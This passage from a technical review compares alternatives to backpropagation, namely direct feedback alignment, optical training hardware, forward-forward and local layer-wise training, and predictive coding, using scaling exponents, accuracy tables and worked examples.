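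Filipovich and colleagues trained decoder-only transformers, the design behind the GPT models, with 57 to 509 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of filtered English web text. They searched for good settings separately for each method and each model, and added a shallow baseline that trained only the top block. By the $6ND$ rule, the largest backpropagation run took $9.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, slightly more than a petaflop-day (one day at a quadrillion operations per second).

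They also made four changes to help direct feedback alignment:

1. They took the error just before the final layer, which turns activations into a score for each token. This shrank the error from 51,200 numbers to between 576 and 1,408. It also means that the error has already passed backward through one layer of exact weights.
2. They used the "macro" version from 2020, with ordinary backpropagation inside each transformer block.
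3. They ignored the skip connections on the way back, so that the feedback passed through a block's fully connected layers before reaching its attention layer.
4. They kept the ReLU nonlinearity in the forward pass but used the derivative of tanh in the backward pass. Tanh suits direct feedback, but using it in both directions made the loss worse.

The second change cancels the saving in compute. According to an appendix to the paper, the modified method uses about $6ND$, the same as backpropagation. Filipovich and colleagues still counted it as $4ND$, and as $2ND$ in their most generous case, which assumes either that parallel updates double the hardware's speed or that a separate processor does all the backward work and its compute isn't counted.

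| Training method | Fitted exponent | Fall in loss, compute doubled | Fall in loss, compute × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | −0.071 | 4.8% | 15.1% |
| Direct feedback alignment | −0.040 | 2.7% | 8.8% |
| Shallow baseline | −0.019 | 1.3% | 4.3% |

Direct feedback alignment did much better than the shallow baseline, so the deeper layers it trained were learning something useful. But backpropagation had lower loss at every compute budget, even in the $2ND$ case, and its lead grew with scale.

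Given these exponents, reducing the compute per update helps little. Saving a third of the compute lets direct feedback alignment train 1.5 times as much on the same compute budget, which lowers its loss by about 1.6%. Saving two thirds lowers it by 4.3%, but backpropagation's lead grows by the same amount each time the budget quadruples. The exponents also imply that backpropagation with 25% less compute has a loss only 2.1% higher, so it beats a method that saves the same amount of compute but has a 5% higher loss.

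The paper's fitted constants are less reliable than its exponents. The paper prints the frontier as $\mathcal{L}(C) = (C_c C)^{\alpha_C}$, where $C_c$ sets the height of the line. At one petaflop-day, this formula gives losses of 0.56 for backpropagation, 0.37 for direct feedback alignment and 0.24 for the shallow baseline, which wrongly ranks backpropagation worst. Dividing $C$ by $C_c$ instead of multiplying gives 1.8, 2.7 and 4.2, which matches the order in the paper's plot, so the printed formula is probably a misprint. Even 1.8 looks too low for such a small model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 1.9 as the loss that no model can get below, though for different training runs.

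### How far the result extends

The study covers one alternative on one kind of network, over a ninefold range of model sizes. Filipovich and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully explore learning-rate schedules or the shape of the network, but they consider the gap too large for this to matter. Their argument is convincing for the claim that backpropagation was ahead at these sizes, but the slope is less certain. According to *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), failing to adjust the training settings properly as models grow makes the whole frontier look worse. Researchers know much more about how to make those adjustments for backpropagation than for direct feedback.

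A pure power law also implies that the loss approaches zero, but text is partly unpredictable, so there is a floor below which no model can reduce the loss. If the loss is 3 and the floor is 1.9, a 4.8% fall is 13% of the reduction still possible. Using an equation that subtracts a floor would change all three exponents and perhaps the ratios between them. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) criticises several of the fits in earlier work and proposes a different way to obtain compute-optimal curves.

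Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for another alternative to backpropagation, or for direct feedback alignment in larger models. The exponent of −0.040 applies to fixed random feedback as people used it in 2022, and learned feedback may scale differently. Lin and colleagues came within 0.05, or about 1%, of backpropagation's loss on WikiText-2. Going by backpropagation's exponent, a 14% reduction in compute would offset that gap. But their method also uses compute to train its surrogate networks, and results on one small dataset can't show whether the gap stays at 1% as models grow.

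### How large would the saving have to be?

A machine that performed each operation far more cheaply could still make an inferior method worthwhile. *SNOO* (2025), a paper about an optimiser, compares methods by their compute factor, which is how many times more compute one method needs to match another's loss. For direct feedback alignment, the factor is

$$k = \left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFA}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{BP}}}\right)^{1/0.040},$$

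where both losses are at the same compute. The small exponent makes $k$ very sensitive to the loss. If the loss is 5% higher, $k$ is 3.4. In the best transformer result that Launay and colleagues reported in 2020, the loss was 3.95 with direct feedback alignment and 3.39 with backpropagation, which makes $k$ about 45. Each operation would then have to be 45 times cheaper for the two methods to break even. This is a rough figure because it combines two different experiments, and the corrected constants from 2022 would make it much larger.

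The required saving also grows with scale. With the fitted exponents, each time backpropagation's compute grows tenfold, direct feedback alignment needs $10^{0.071/0.040}$, or about 60 times as much, to match it, so the required saving grows about sixfold. Training a model with 250 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens takes $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, about 160,000 times as many as the largest run in the study. If both fitted lines stayed straight that far, the required saving would be about 10,000 times larger than at 509 million parameters. Extrapolating a straight line over five orders of magnitude is unreliable, but a method with a flatter slope clearly needs a saving that increases with scale.

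### Training with light

Filipovich and his three co-authors all worked at LightOn, a company that had built an optical processor suited to direct feedback alignment, so they had good reason to hope for a better result. Wang, Müller and colleagues used this processor to train several networks, including a language model with over a billion parameters (*Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, 2024).

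The processor performs only one step, multiplying the output error by a random matrix. A laser shines on an array of tiny mirrors, which switch parts of the beam on or off to encode the error. The light scatters through a disordered material, and a camera records the pattern. Scattering mixes every input into every output in a fixed, random way, which has the same effect as multiplying by a huge random matrix. The matrix's values can be unknown, because direct feedback only requires them to stay roughly constant. The matrix changed by about 3% over 20 hours, and simulations suggested that training could tolerate much more.

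At full size, the processor does the equivalent of 1,500 trillion operations per second using less than 30 watts. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing this with the speed of an electronic chip. Each error value must be rounded to −1, 0 or 1, each projection takes four passes through the device, and users can't choose the matrix.

The language model had 1.07 billion parameters, of which about 330 million received the optical signal directly. Backpropagation carried that signal through the rest of each block and trained the top block and final layer with exact gradients. The training text was 1.2 million tokens of film dialogue, with a vocabulary of 1,016 tokens, and the model could process only 24 tokens at a time. It had almost 900 parameters per token of text, while the largest model in the 2022 study had 59 tokens per parameter. The experiment therefore shows that the equipment can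 train a large transformer, but it provides very little evidence of how well the method would learn from a large body of text.

When all three methods used the same settings, chosen to suit the optical method, backpropagation and ordinary direct feedback alignment reached similar training losses, and the optical version did somewhat worse. Wang and colleagues also ran backpropagation with its own best settings, which is a fairer baseline, and they acknowledge that optical training underperformed backpropagation. On a climate-prediction task with only 894 training examples but very large inputs and outputs, the optical method came close to backpropagation under shared settings, but they say it did not outperform backpropagation there either.

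Optical training was also much slower on every real task:

| Task | Network | Optical training | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film dialogue | Language transformer, 1.07 billion parameters | about 20 hours | about 2 hours |
| Climate prediction | Vision transformer, 134 million | about 13 hours | 53 minutes |
| Generating digits | Diffusion transformer, 129 million | 46.9 hours | 6.7 hours |
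| Generating animal faces | Diffusion transformer, 129 million | 14.2 hours | 2.1 hours |

The main reason is that the processor speeds up a step that already took little computation. In the language model, the random projection takes about 4 million multiplications per token, while the forward pass takes over a billion. A GPU spends almost no time on the projection, whereas the optical system is delayed by its mirrors and camera each time.

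This delay matters less in very large fully connected networks. With 96 layers of 3,080 units, optical training took 13.09 milliseconds per example and backpropagation took 13.39, a 2% advantage. The optical method was also faster in networks of up to 2.7 billion parameters. But Wang and colleagues used random data for these tests and timed a fixed number of steps, so the results don't show how long either method would take to reach a given accuracy.

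The energy measurements have the same limitation. In a network with 100 layers of 4,200 units, backpropagation used 26.1 joules per example, direct feedback alignment on a GPU used 21.6, and the optical version used 19.6. More than two thirds of the saving came from skipping the backward error pass, and the rest came from the optics. If a transformer could save the same 25%, the exponent of −0.040 relating loss to training compute implies that using the saved energy for more training would lower its loss by about 1%.

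Wang and colleagues argue that the 2022 conclusion need not apply to optics, because the time an optical computation takes doesn't depend on the number of operations in the usual way. They also point out that the processor can handle vectors with a million entries, far more than current models need. But the $2ND$ case already assumed that the backward pass and the weight updates took no compute, and backpropagation still performed better. An optical processor that performs only the random projection leaves the forward pass and the weight updates on the GPU, so it saves less than that case assumed.

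### Parallel training on GPUs

Updating all layers at once is also supposed to speed up training. Filipovich and colleagues note that the best large training systems already use about half of their chips' theoretical capacity, so perfect parallelism could at most double the speed. Their $2ND$ case includes this doubling.

Wang and colleagues expect direct feedback alignment to cut training time by around 24% in very large fully connected networks. But when they used it on vision and diffusion transformers, training took as long as with backpropagation on the same GPU, probably because backpropagation still ran inside every block.

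Lin and colleagues reported a fourfold faster backward pass, but this speedup depends on giving every module its own processor. The network still needs as many operations in total, and the extra processors could have processed other training examples instead. Faster updates are useful when someone needs a single result quickly, but in large-scale training the total cost usually matters more.

### Analog networks

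A machine that ran the whole network physically could save much more energy, because the forward pass would also use less. In the 2024 version of their review, Momeni and colleagues cite a projection that optical hardware could run existing language models about 100 times more efficiently than the best digital electronics of 2023. For models needing 10,000 times as much computation, the advantage could be 10,000-fold or even 100,000-fold. The advantage grows because the optical energy per operation falls as the vectors being multiplied get longer, while a digital chip uses about the same energy for every operation.

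A hundredfold saving would offset the 45-fold penalty estimated above for a small transformer, but not the much larger penalty that the fitted slopes imply for a frontier model. The projection is also for running a trained model rather than training one, and energy is only part of the price of a machine.

Cheap hardware helps an alternative overtake backpropagation only if backpropagation can't use the same hardware. Early experiments with physical networks used training methods without gradients. *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021) introduced physics-aware training, which runs the forward pass on the physical device and simulates the backward pass on a digital computer. It works on many kinds of device. Momeni and colleagues call the move to such hybrid methods a critical step for the field because they scale better. But since these methods still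 need a digital computer, one that trains entirely on the device could still have an advantage.

Direct feedback alignment is an obvious candidate for physical hardware because random projections are easy to build, but Momeni and colleagues report few physical versions of it. The method still needs the derivative of each layer's nonlinearity, and it works only on devices whose linear and nonlinear parts can be separated. One variant replaces the exact derivative with a function that correlates with it. Ehrenstein (2025), in *Physics Magazine*, describes a newer scheme that combines direct feedback alignment with optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system. In tests on an optoelectronic circuit, the scheme learned quickly and tolerated noise well.

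Momeni and colleagues say an ideal training method for physical networks would work without a mathematical model of the device, save time and energy during training, and tolerate noise and differences between copies of the device. They say no known method fully achieves any of these.

### Did backpropagation win a hardware lottery?

Wang and colleagues present their optical system as a way out of the "hardware lottery". This is Sara Hooker's term for the tendency of research ideas to succeed because they suit the available chips and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Backpropagation has benefited from this, since GPUs suit its dense matrix operations and standard software automatically computes the derivatives of almost any network.

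However, the argument is a fairly weak defence of direct feedback alignment. That method's main operations are also dense matrix multiplications, so GPUs suit it well. Filipovich and colleagues also compared the methods by counting operations rather than hours, so faster GPU code for backpropagation could not have affected their result. The argument that GPUs put a method at a disadvantage is much stronger for methods that rely on sparse activity or physical dynamics.

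Researchers tend to choose architectures and settings that work well with backpropagation, and this is a more serious source of bias. Such choices can matter a lot. In Wang and colleagues' climate experiments, backpropagation did far worse than the optical method at training a fully connected network with 1.3 billion parameters, using settings that suited optical training. An architecture designed for direct feedback from the start might scale better than the adapted GPT models of 2022, and nobody has tested enough such architectures to rule this out.

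Momeni and colleagues make a similar point about physical networks. They describe transformers as the latest algorithm to succeed partly because it suits hardware that scales, and they think very large analog machines will need their own algorithms. But a new combination of hardware and algorithm would have to compete with improving digital systems and the infrastructure already built around them. They estimate that analog hardware would need to be thousands or even millions of times more energy-efficient to be commercially viable.

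## Can each layer learn from its own objective, as in the forward-forward algorithm?

Target propagation and feedback alignment both start from an error at the output and send it down to the lower layers. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 paper that made backpropagation popular, published the forward-forward algorithm, which sends nothing down. Because each layer has its own objective, it can update as soon as it has computed its activations. This removes weight transport, backward locking and update locking, and a layer can discard its activations before the next layer starts.

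### Telling true pairs from false ones

The algorithm uses two forward passes. The first takes positive data, such as an image with its correct label written into the pixels in one corner. The second takes negative data, such as the same image with a wrong label. Each layer computes a score called goodness, the sum of its squared activations, and compares it with a threshold $\theta$. *NetworkFF* (2025) gives the resulting probability that the input is real:

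$$G = \sum_j h_j^2, \qquad p(\text{real}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G-\theta)}}$$

Take a layer with two units and a threshold of 3. If the true pair produces activations of (1, 2), the goodness is 5 and the probability is 0.88. If the false pair produces (1, 1), the goodness is 2 and the probability is 0.27. The layer's loss is the cross-entropy of the two guesses,

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\big(1 + e^{\theta - G_{\text{pos}}}\big) + \log\big(1 + e^{G_{\text{neg}} - \theta}\big),$$

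which comes to 0.13 + 0.31 = 0.44. Gradient descent on this loss pushes the first pair of activations up, in the direction (0.24, 0.48), and the second pair down, in the direction (−0.54, −0.54). The layer still uses a gradient, but the gradient crosses only that layer.

The algorithm rescales each layer's activations to a standard length before passing them to the next layer. Goodness is the squared length, so without this step the next layer could get a good score by passing the length along, as Giannitrapani and Frezza (2026) explain in *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective*. With a standard length of 1, the activations become (0.45, 0.89) and (0.71, 0.71). They now differ only in direction, so the next layer has to use direction to separate them again.

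To classify a new image, the network runs once with each possible label and picks the one with the highest total goodness. That takes ten passes on CIFAR-10 and would take 1,000 on ImageNet. A faster alternative trains an ordinary classifier on the activations and needs only one pass, but it is less accurate. *Contrastive Forward-Forward* (Aghagolzadeh and Ezoji, 2025) found that it reduced a small vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.2% to 65.3%.

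Hinton subtitled his paper *Some Preliminary Investigations*, and the results were modest. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (Gong, Staszewski and Xu, 2025) reports that the algorithm reached 98.69% accuracy on MNIST. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (Chen, 2026) reports about 59% on CIFAR-10 in a network without shared filters. That low score partly reflects the architecture, since networks without shared filters do poorly on CIFAR-10 under any training method. Aghagolzadeh and Ezoji got only 54.2% from a four-layer fully connected network trained with backpropagation.

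Forward-forward falls far behind backpropagation on convolutional networks. In *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks*, Yousefiramandi (2026) trained the same standard convolutional network with both methods on CIFAR-10. Backpropagation reached 90.08% accuracy and plain forward-forward reached 29.85%.

### Why extra layers add so little

Gong and colleagues applied forward-forward to a small convolutional network and measured how well each layer could classify CIFAR-10 by itself. Accuracy fell with depth, although later layers are supposed to improve on earlier ones.

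A likely reason is that no layer receives information about what the later layers need. The first convolutional layer processes only tiny patches of the image, so the most useful thing it can do is detect edges and textures, which later layers can combine into wheels and eventually trucks. But edges alone hardly distinguish trucks from ships, so the layer's own objective does little to reward detecting them. Aghagolzadeh and Ezoji make a similar argument, and they expect transformers to suit the method better because a single transformer block does much more than a single convolutional layer.

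The goodness score, a sum of squares, is also a questionable choice. Giannitrapani and Frezza worked out that it is the best possible test of whether an input is real if the inputs to the nonlinearity follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, and if real inputs differ from fake ones only in having a larger spread. In the convolutional networks they measured, the spread for real inputs was only 1.0 to 1.2 times as large as for fake ones, so there was little difference for the score to detect.

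Some variants drop the threshold and compare the two goodness scores directly, but a layer can then lower its loss just by making its weights larger. Doubling the weights in the example would turn scores of 5 and 2 into 20 and 8, so the difference would grow from 3 to 12 although the layer separates the inputs no better. In Giannitrapani and Frezza's experiments, the scale grew by a factor of 133 without the threshold and 1.4 with it. Limiting the growth did not improve what the network learned, but using a goodness score that ignores scale did, and it closed between 16% and 61% of the gap to backpropagation. Giannitrapani and Frezza still describe forward-forward as far behind backpropagation on every task they measured.

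### Free-riding

Some variants try to make layers cooperate by adding up goodness across the network, so each block's loss depends on the total so far. Yousefiramandi shows that this has a side effect called free-riding. Let $m$ be a block's own margin, its goodness for the true pair minus its goodness for the false one, and let $P$ be the total margin of the earlier blocks. The block's loss is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-\beta(m + \gamma P)}\big),$$

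where $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss falls and $\gamma$ sets how much the earlier blocks count. If they have already separated the pair, the loss is close to zero whatever the block does. Compared with a block that trains on its own margin alone, its gradient shrinks by the factor

$$R = \frac{1 + e^{\beta m}}{1 + e^{\beta(m + \gamma P)}}$$

With $\beta = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.7$, values used in the experiments, a block with a margin of 0.5 keeps 0.4% of its gradient when the earlier total is 2. In a trained four-block network, the second, third and fourth blocks lost between 93% and 96% of their training signal on average.

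This problem probably explains little of forward-forward's poor results, because fixing it barely changed accuracy. The simplest repair sets $\gamma$ to zero, so that each block trains only on its own margin. This and a related repair made deeper blocks separate the classes up to 5 times better on CIFAR-100 and 45 times better in an eight-block network on CIFAR-10, but accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

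Part of the reason is that the prediction depends only on the total goodness, so which block supplies it doesn't matter. But retrained versions disagreed with each other on 13% to 26% of test images while scoring about the same overall, so the repair did more than move the same evidence around.

Architecture mattered far more than the repairs. Yousefiramandi's design, built from attention blocks, reached 89.03% on CIFAR-10 with forward-forward. With backpropagation, the same design reached 93.85% with data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and 87.43% without it, so a careless comparison could put either method ahead. The design also uses backpropagation inside each block, so it eases the problem of weak individual layers by making each "layer" much larger.

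### Greedy training with side networks

An older approach, greedy layer-wise training, gives the early layers an easier task. Each layer has a small side network that predicts the label from the layer's output. The layer and its side network train together on ordinary cross-entropy, and no gradient reaches the layers below. After training, the side networks are no longer needed.

If the side network has two or three layers of its own, the main layer only has to produce features that those layers can use to separate the classes, rather than separate them itself. This is much closer to its role in the full network. The side network stands in for the rest of the network and takes less compute, much as the surrogates that Lin and colleagues used for direct feedback did.

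Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon showed in 2019, three years before Hinton's paper, that greedy training could scale to ImageNet. *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu, 2026) reports that two later methods, InfoPro (2021) and AugLocal (2024), also work at that scale. It also notes that these methods run backpropagation inside blocks of the main network and through side networks with several layers. Greedy training got further than forward-forward by allowing the gradient to cross more layers.

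### Forward-forward becomes a local classifier

Recent forward-forward methods for convolutional networks have moved towards the same design. Researchers first dropped the negative pass by giving each class its own group of channels in every layer and training the correct class's group to be the most active. A channel is the map of activations that one filter produces. This works for ten classes, but with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, every layer would need a very large number of channels.

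Gong and colleagues avoided this by making the number of channels independent of the number of classes. Their method divides each channel's map into patches and computes the mean squared activation in each patch, which replaces the single goodness score with a long list of values. A fixed random matrix converts the list into one score per class, and the layer trains on the cross-entropy of those scores. A final linear classifier combines features from all layers except the first.

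With this method, later layers did classify better than earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, an eight-layer network called VGG8 came within about one percentage point of backpropagation's accuracy. On full ImageNet, the same design reached 23.04% top-1 accuracy, about half of backpropagation's 46.16%.

The paper's main ImageNet result is 51.58% accuracy, from a ResNet-18 with four times the usual number of channels. The paper gives no backpropagation baseline for this result, but a ResNet-18 of ordinary width reached about 70% with backpropagation in the feedback-alignment experiments. The local method therefore scored about 18 points lower with a far larger network, since making every layer four times wider gives most layers 16 times as many weights.

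Gong and colleagues also list a much higher figure, 69.22% on ImageNet with ResNet-18, for another alternative, recursive local representation alignment (Ororbia and colleagues, 2023). This method derives each layer's target from the layer above, so it is closer to target propagation than to forward-forward, and it has to finish the forward pass before it can update. The comparison gives no matched baseline for it.

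Jiang and colleagues improved the goodness score again. Squaring each channel separately loses information about which channels are active together. Suppose two channels each have an activation of 1 at one place in an image and 0 elsewhere. Each channel's squared activations add up to 1 whether or not the two respond at the same place. If the layer adds the channels before squaring, the total is 4 when they respond at the same place and 2 when they don't. Including such combinations, and measuring them over both large and small regions, raised accuracy from 64.87% to 71.60% on ImageNet-100 and from 43.25% to 50.38% on Tiny ImageNet.

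They also replaced the fixed random matrix with a trained one, so each layer now has a small trained classifier attached. This is very nearly greedy layer-wise training with the smallest possible side network. The table gives the main results for methods that block all gradients between convolutional layers:

| Experiment | Network | Dataset | Local training | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
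| Gong and colleagues | VGG8 | CIFAR-10 | 90.50% | 91.68% |
| Chen | VGG8 | CIFAR-10 | 91.33% | 93.73% |
| Gong and colleagues | VGG8 | CIFAR-100 | 65.34% | 69.11% |
| Chen | VGG8 | CIFAR-100 | 67.28% | 73.21% |
| Jiang and colleagues | VGG8 | CIFAR-100 | 70.80% | 70.22% |
| Jiang and colleagues | VGG-16 | Tiny ImageNet | 50.30% | 54.17% |
| Jiang and colleagues | VGG-16 | ImageNet-100 | 73.01% | 87.61% |
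| Gong and colleagues | VGG8 | ImageNet | 23.04% | 46.16% |

Local training beats backpropagation only on CIFAR-100, but the backpropagation baseline there is three points below the one Chen got from a similar network. Local training trails by almost 15 points on ImageNet-100 and by 23 on full ImageNet.

Jiang and colleagues also ran the most informative experiment on how accuracy changes when gradients cross more layers. They trained VGG-16 in blocks, with gradients flowing only within each block, and varied the block size. On ImageNet-100, the harder task, accuracy rose from 73.01% with single layers to 78.22% with blocks of two, 83.98% with blocks of four and 87.61% with ordinary backpropagation. On Tiny ImageNet, blocks of two gave no improvement, but blocks of four matched backpropagation. The backpropagation network differs slightly from the others because it keeps VGG-16's large fully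 connected layers.

### Synthetic tasks and real images

To test whether local training was becoming competitive, Chen first built a strong version of it. In this version, each layer learns a "temperature" that scales its goodness scores, and a final classifier combines features from several layers. When Chen submitted the paper in May 2026, this version had the best published forward-forward results on nine image datasets.

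The comparison with backpropagation is unusually careful. The main baseline used the same VGG8 layers, the same training settings and a classifier at every layer, but let gradients flow through the whole network. Its accuracy was 2.40 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 5.93 points higher on CIFAR-100, and a second pair of runs gave almost the same gaps. Backpropagation with a single classifier at the top did even better on CIFAR-10, at 94.80%. Chen picked the best checkpoint by test accuracy for both methods, so all these accuracies are slightly too high.

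On artificial data, by contrast, local training improved relative to the matched baseline as the number of classes grew. Chen used a small random "teacher" network to label 20,000 random inputs, then trained four-layer students to predict the labels. Local training was 0.23 points behind the baseline with 5 classes, 0.84 points ahead with 10, and 2.00 points ahead with 50. But on CIFAR-10, which also has 10 classes, it trailed by 2.42 points (the average of two runs). The synthetic results alone could therefore mislead someone into expecting local training to overtake backpropagation as tasks grow.

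Chen's explanation is that adding classes mainly adds outputs in the synthetic task, but in real images it also makes the distinctions finer, such as telling a maple from an oak instead of a tree from a truck. CIFAR-100 allows a direct test because every image has both a fine label (one of 100) and a coarse one (one of 20). After 50 epochs, the gap to backpropagation was 11.35 points on fine labels and 7.99 on coarse ones.

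That supports the explanation only weakly, because neither network had finished training, and by 400 epochs the gap on fine labels had shrunk by 5.42 points, more than the difference between the two tests. The main claim doesn't depend on this probe. The winner on the synthetic tasks lost on real images, so those tasks are a poor guide to how local training scales.

Chen's results on larger images are less conclusive. The method reached 49.4% on ImageNet-100, which Chen describes as a ceiling on real data. The comparison figure of 75.6% comes from a different network, a ResNet-50 that learned its features without labels. Local training can also go well beyond 49.4%, since Jiang and colleagues reached 73.01% with it. But their matched baseline reached 87.61%, so a large gap remains.

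Chen also suggests that many improvements to forward-forward partly substitute for what backpropagation provides. Writing the label into the image gives every layer access to the right answer, which backpropagation delivers through the gradient. Combining several layers' predictions at the end makes up for layers that could not coordinate during training. This explanation fits the history well, but Chen acknowledges that the experiments don't establish it. The baseline and the local method differed in their objectives and classifiers as well as their gradients, so any of these could account for part of the gap between them.

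### Does local training save memory?

If each layer can discard its activations immediately, memory use should hardly grow with depth. Gong and colleagues calculated that their method stores 1/120 as much activation data as backpropagation on CIFAR-100.

Researchers measured much smaller memory savings on real GPUs. Chen found that local training of VGG8 used 1.54 GB and backpropagation used 1.59 GB. With larger images on an 8 GB card, backpropagation ran out of memory at a batch size of 128, while local training fitted in 7.90 GB. The standard remedy is gradient accumulation, which processes a batch in parts and adds up the gradients. With the batch split in two, backpropagation needed only 4.18 GB and ran 14% faster than local training.

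Jiang and colleagues measured a larger reduction in memory, from 16.75 GB to 10.18 GB. About 1.2 GB of this came from removing VGG-16's fully connected layers, and they did not compare against gradient accumulation. On a GPU, their network with four-layer blocks used 8.74 GB, less than the strictly layer-wise version, because it had fewer local classifiers to run. The four-layer version, which uses more backpropagation, was also more accurate.

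Local training also lets each layer run on its own device. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this would give a speedup of at most 5.2 times for their 16 layers. The 16 devices would then do the work of about five, which is the same drawback that parallel direct feedback has.

### Transformers and language models

Aghagolzadeh and Ezoji adapted forward-forward to small vision transformers and replaced its objective with a contrastive one. The network processes two randomly altered copies of each image, and every block learns to give similar activations to images of the same class and different activations to images of different classes. The requirement is looser for early blocks, which leaves later blocks room to improve. Each transformer block counts as one layer, so the gradient passes through its attention and fully connected parts.

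These are the results when the only augmentation was random cropping and flipping:

| Dataset and measure | Original forward-forward | Contrastive version | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, top-1 accuracy | 76.21% | 80.42% | 76.92% |
| CIFAR-100, top-5 accuracy | 72.15% | 80.39% | 78.12% |
| Tiny ImageNet, top-10 accuracy | 62.11% | 73.23% | 74.01% |

The original algorithm nearly matched backpropagation on CIFAR-10 but fell 12 points behind on Tiny ImageNet. The contrastive version did better than backpropagation on two of the three datasets, largely because the networks trained with backpropagation overfit. With stronger augmentation, the smallest network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by more than 9 points under backpropagation, to 86.33%, but by only 1.3 points under the contrastive method, to 81.73%. Local objectives seem to limit overfitting. Consistent with this, the contrastive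 method also did better than backpropagation when the researchers removed 80% of the training images.

The figures for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are not top-1 accuracies, but Jiang and colleagues list them beside other methods' top-1 results, which makes them look far better than they are.

The name "forward-forward" now covers different methods. Yousefiramandi's networks and Giannitrapani and Frezza's still learn by contrasting real inputs with false ones. Aghagolzadeh and Ezoji keep two passes but contrast images with each other, and using a single pass lowered their results by at most 2.2 points. The convolutional networks of Gong, Chen and Jiang and their colleagues use one pass and ordinary labels. They keep the squared activations and pass no gradients between layers, but they are local supervised classifiers. *Mono-Forward* (2025) also treats the objective and the locality of forward-forward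 as separate properties. The best convolutional results are therefore evidence about local training in general, but little evidence about Hinton's contrast between real and false data.

No one appears to have published a language model trained with forward-forward. Aghagolzadeh and Ezoji list the method's restriction to classification as a drawback, but this doesn't rule out language models in principle, because predicting the next token is a classification task. Hinton's original way of making predictions would be impractical, since each prediction would need a separate pass for every token in the vocabulary.

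A local classifier in every block is more realistic. In a model with a width of 1,408 and a vocabulary of 51,200 tokens, like the largest in Filipovich and colleagues' study, each classifier would have 72 million weights, three times as many as the transformer block it trains. At a width of 12,288, it would be only about a third the size of the block, so the extra weights would be tolerable in a large model. Accuracy is a bigger concern than size, because every block would have to learn to predict the next token directly, with no training signal for features that only become useful several blocks later. On images, that restriction has reduced accuracy more as the tasks got harder.

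## Does predictive coding match backpropagation as networks grow?

Unlike forward-forward, predictive coding has one objective for the whole network, but the error spreads gradually between neighbouring layers instead of through a separate backward pass. Rao and Ballard proposed it in 1999 as a model of information processing in the brain. Whittington and Bogacz adapted it to train neural networks in 2017, according to *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues, 2024). For years it worked only in networks of up to about seven layers. In June 2026, a version that borrows from a related method, equilibrium propagation, came within 1.5 percentage points of backpropagation on full ImageNet.

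### Settling before learning

In an ordinary network, a layer's activations are whatever the layer below makes them. In a predictive coding network, the computation from below is only a prediction, and the activations can deviate from it. The deviation is the layer's prediction error, and the energy of the network is half the sum of all the squared errors:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \|\epsilon_l\|^2, \qquad \epsilon_l = h_l - f_l(h_{l-1})$$

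Here $f_l$ is the ordinary computation of layer $l$, with its weights and nonlinearity. Training on one example takes four steps:

1. The network runs forward, so every activation equals its prediction and every error is zero.
2. The algorithm clamps the output, which means that it overwrites the output with the correct answer and holds it there. The top layer now has an error.
3. In the inference phase, the weights stay fixed while the hidden activations move by gradient descent on the energy until they settle.
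4. In the learning phase, each layer takes a gradient step on its own squared error. This step uses only the layer's error and the activations below it, so it is a local learning rule.

When the trained network classifies a new image, no label influences its output, so all errors stay at zero. The network then works like an ordinary feedforward network and is just as fast.

In the three-weight chain, clamping the output to 2 instead of 3 creates an error of −1 at the top and an energy of 0.5, which equals the ordinary loss. The lower activation then settles from 2 to 1.57 and the upper one from 6 to 4.57. From bottom to top, the errors end at −0.429, −0.143 and −0.286, and the energy drops to 0.143, most of it in the hidden layers. *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (2022) describes the energy as the backpropagation loss plus a residual energy.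 In this example, settling lowers the loss and raises the residual energy.

The activations stop moving when each layer's error balances the pull from the layer above,

$$\epsilon_l = D_{l+1}^{T}\,\epsilon_{l+1},$$

where $D_{l+1}$ contains the derivatives of layer $l+1$'s prediction with respect to the activations of layer $l$. In the chain, the upper error is 0.5 times the output error, and the lower error is 3 times the upper one. This is backpropagation's own recursion, so the errors have the same ratio as its error signals, 1.5 : 0.5 : 1.

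### When the updates equal backpropagation's

The errors match in proportion, but each weight's update also depends on the activation below it, and the activations have moved. The updates in the chain are proportional to (1.5, 0.79, 4.57), while the true gradient is (1.5, 1, 6). The gradient alignment is still 0.997. In a nonlinear network, the updates also differ because the derivatives in $D$ change as the activations move.

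Both differences disappear if the activations keep their values from the forward pass. One way to do this is to freeze the activations and derivatives at those values and let only the errors settle. Another is to nudge the output so slightly that the activations hardly move, then scale the tiny errors back up. Whittington and Bogacz showed that predictive coding approximates backpropagation's gradient, and Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley extended the result in 2022 from layered networks to arbitrary computation graphs.

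In principle, predictive coding can do anything backpropagation can, and these results are sometimes taken as evidence of that. But the network has to settle anew on each batch, which takes many passes where backpropagation takes one. Gentle pulls also produce very small signals, which can be swamped by a computer's rounding errors or a physical device's noise. And the more closely predictive coding matches backpropagation, the less reason there is to expect it to learn better.

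The recursion also contains $D_{l+1}^{T}$, and therefore the transposed weights, so predictive coding does not solve weight transport even though it updates its weights locally. It also does not really escape backward locking, because the lower layers cannot learn until the error has spread down to them.

### Accuracy fell as networks got deeper

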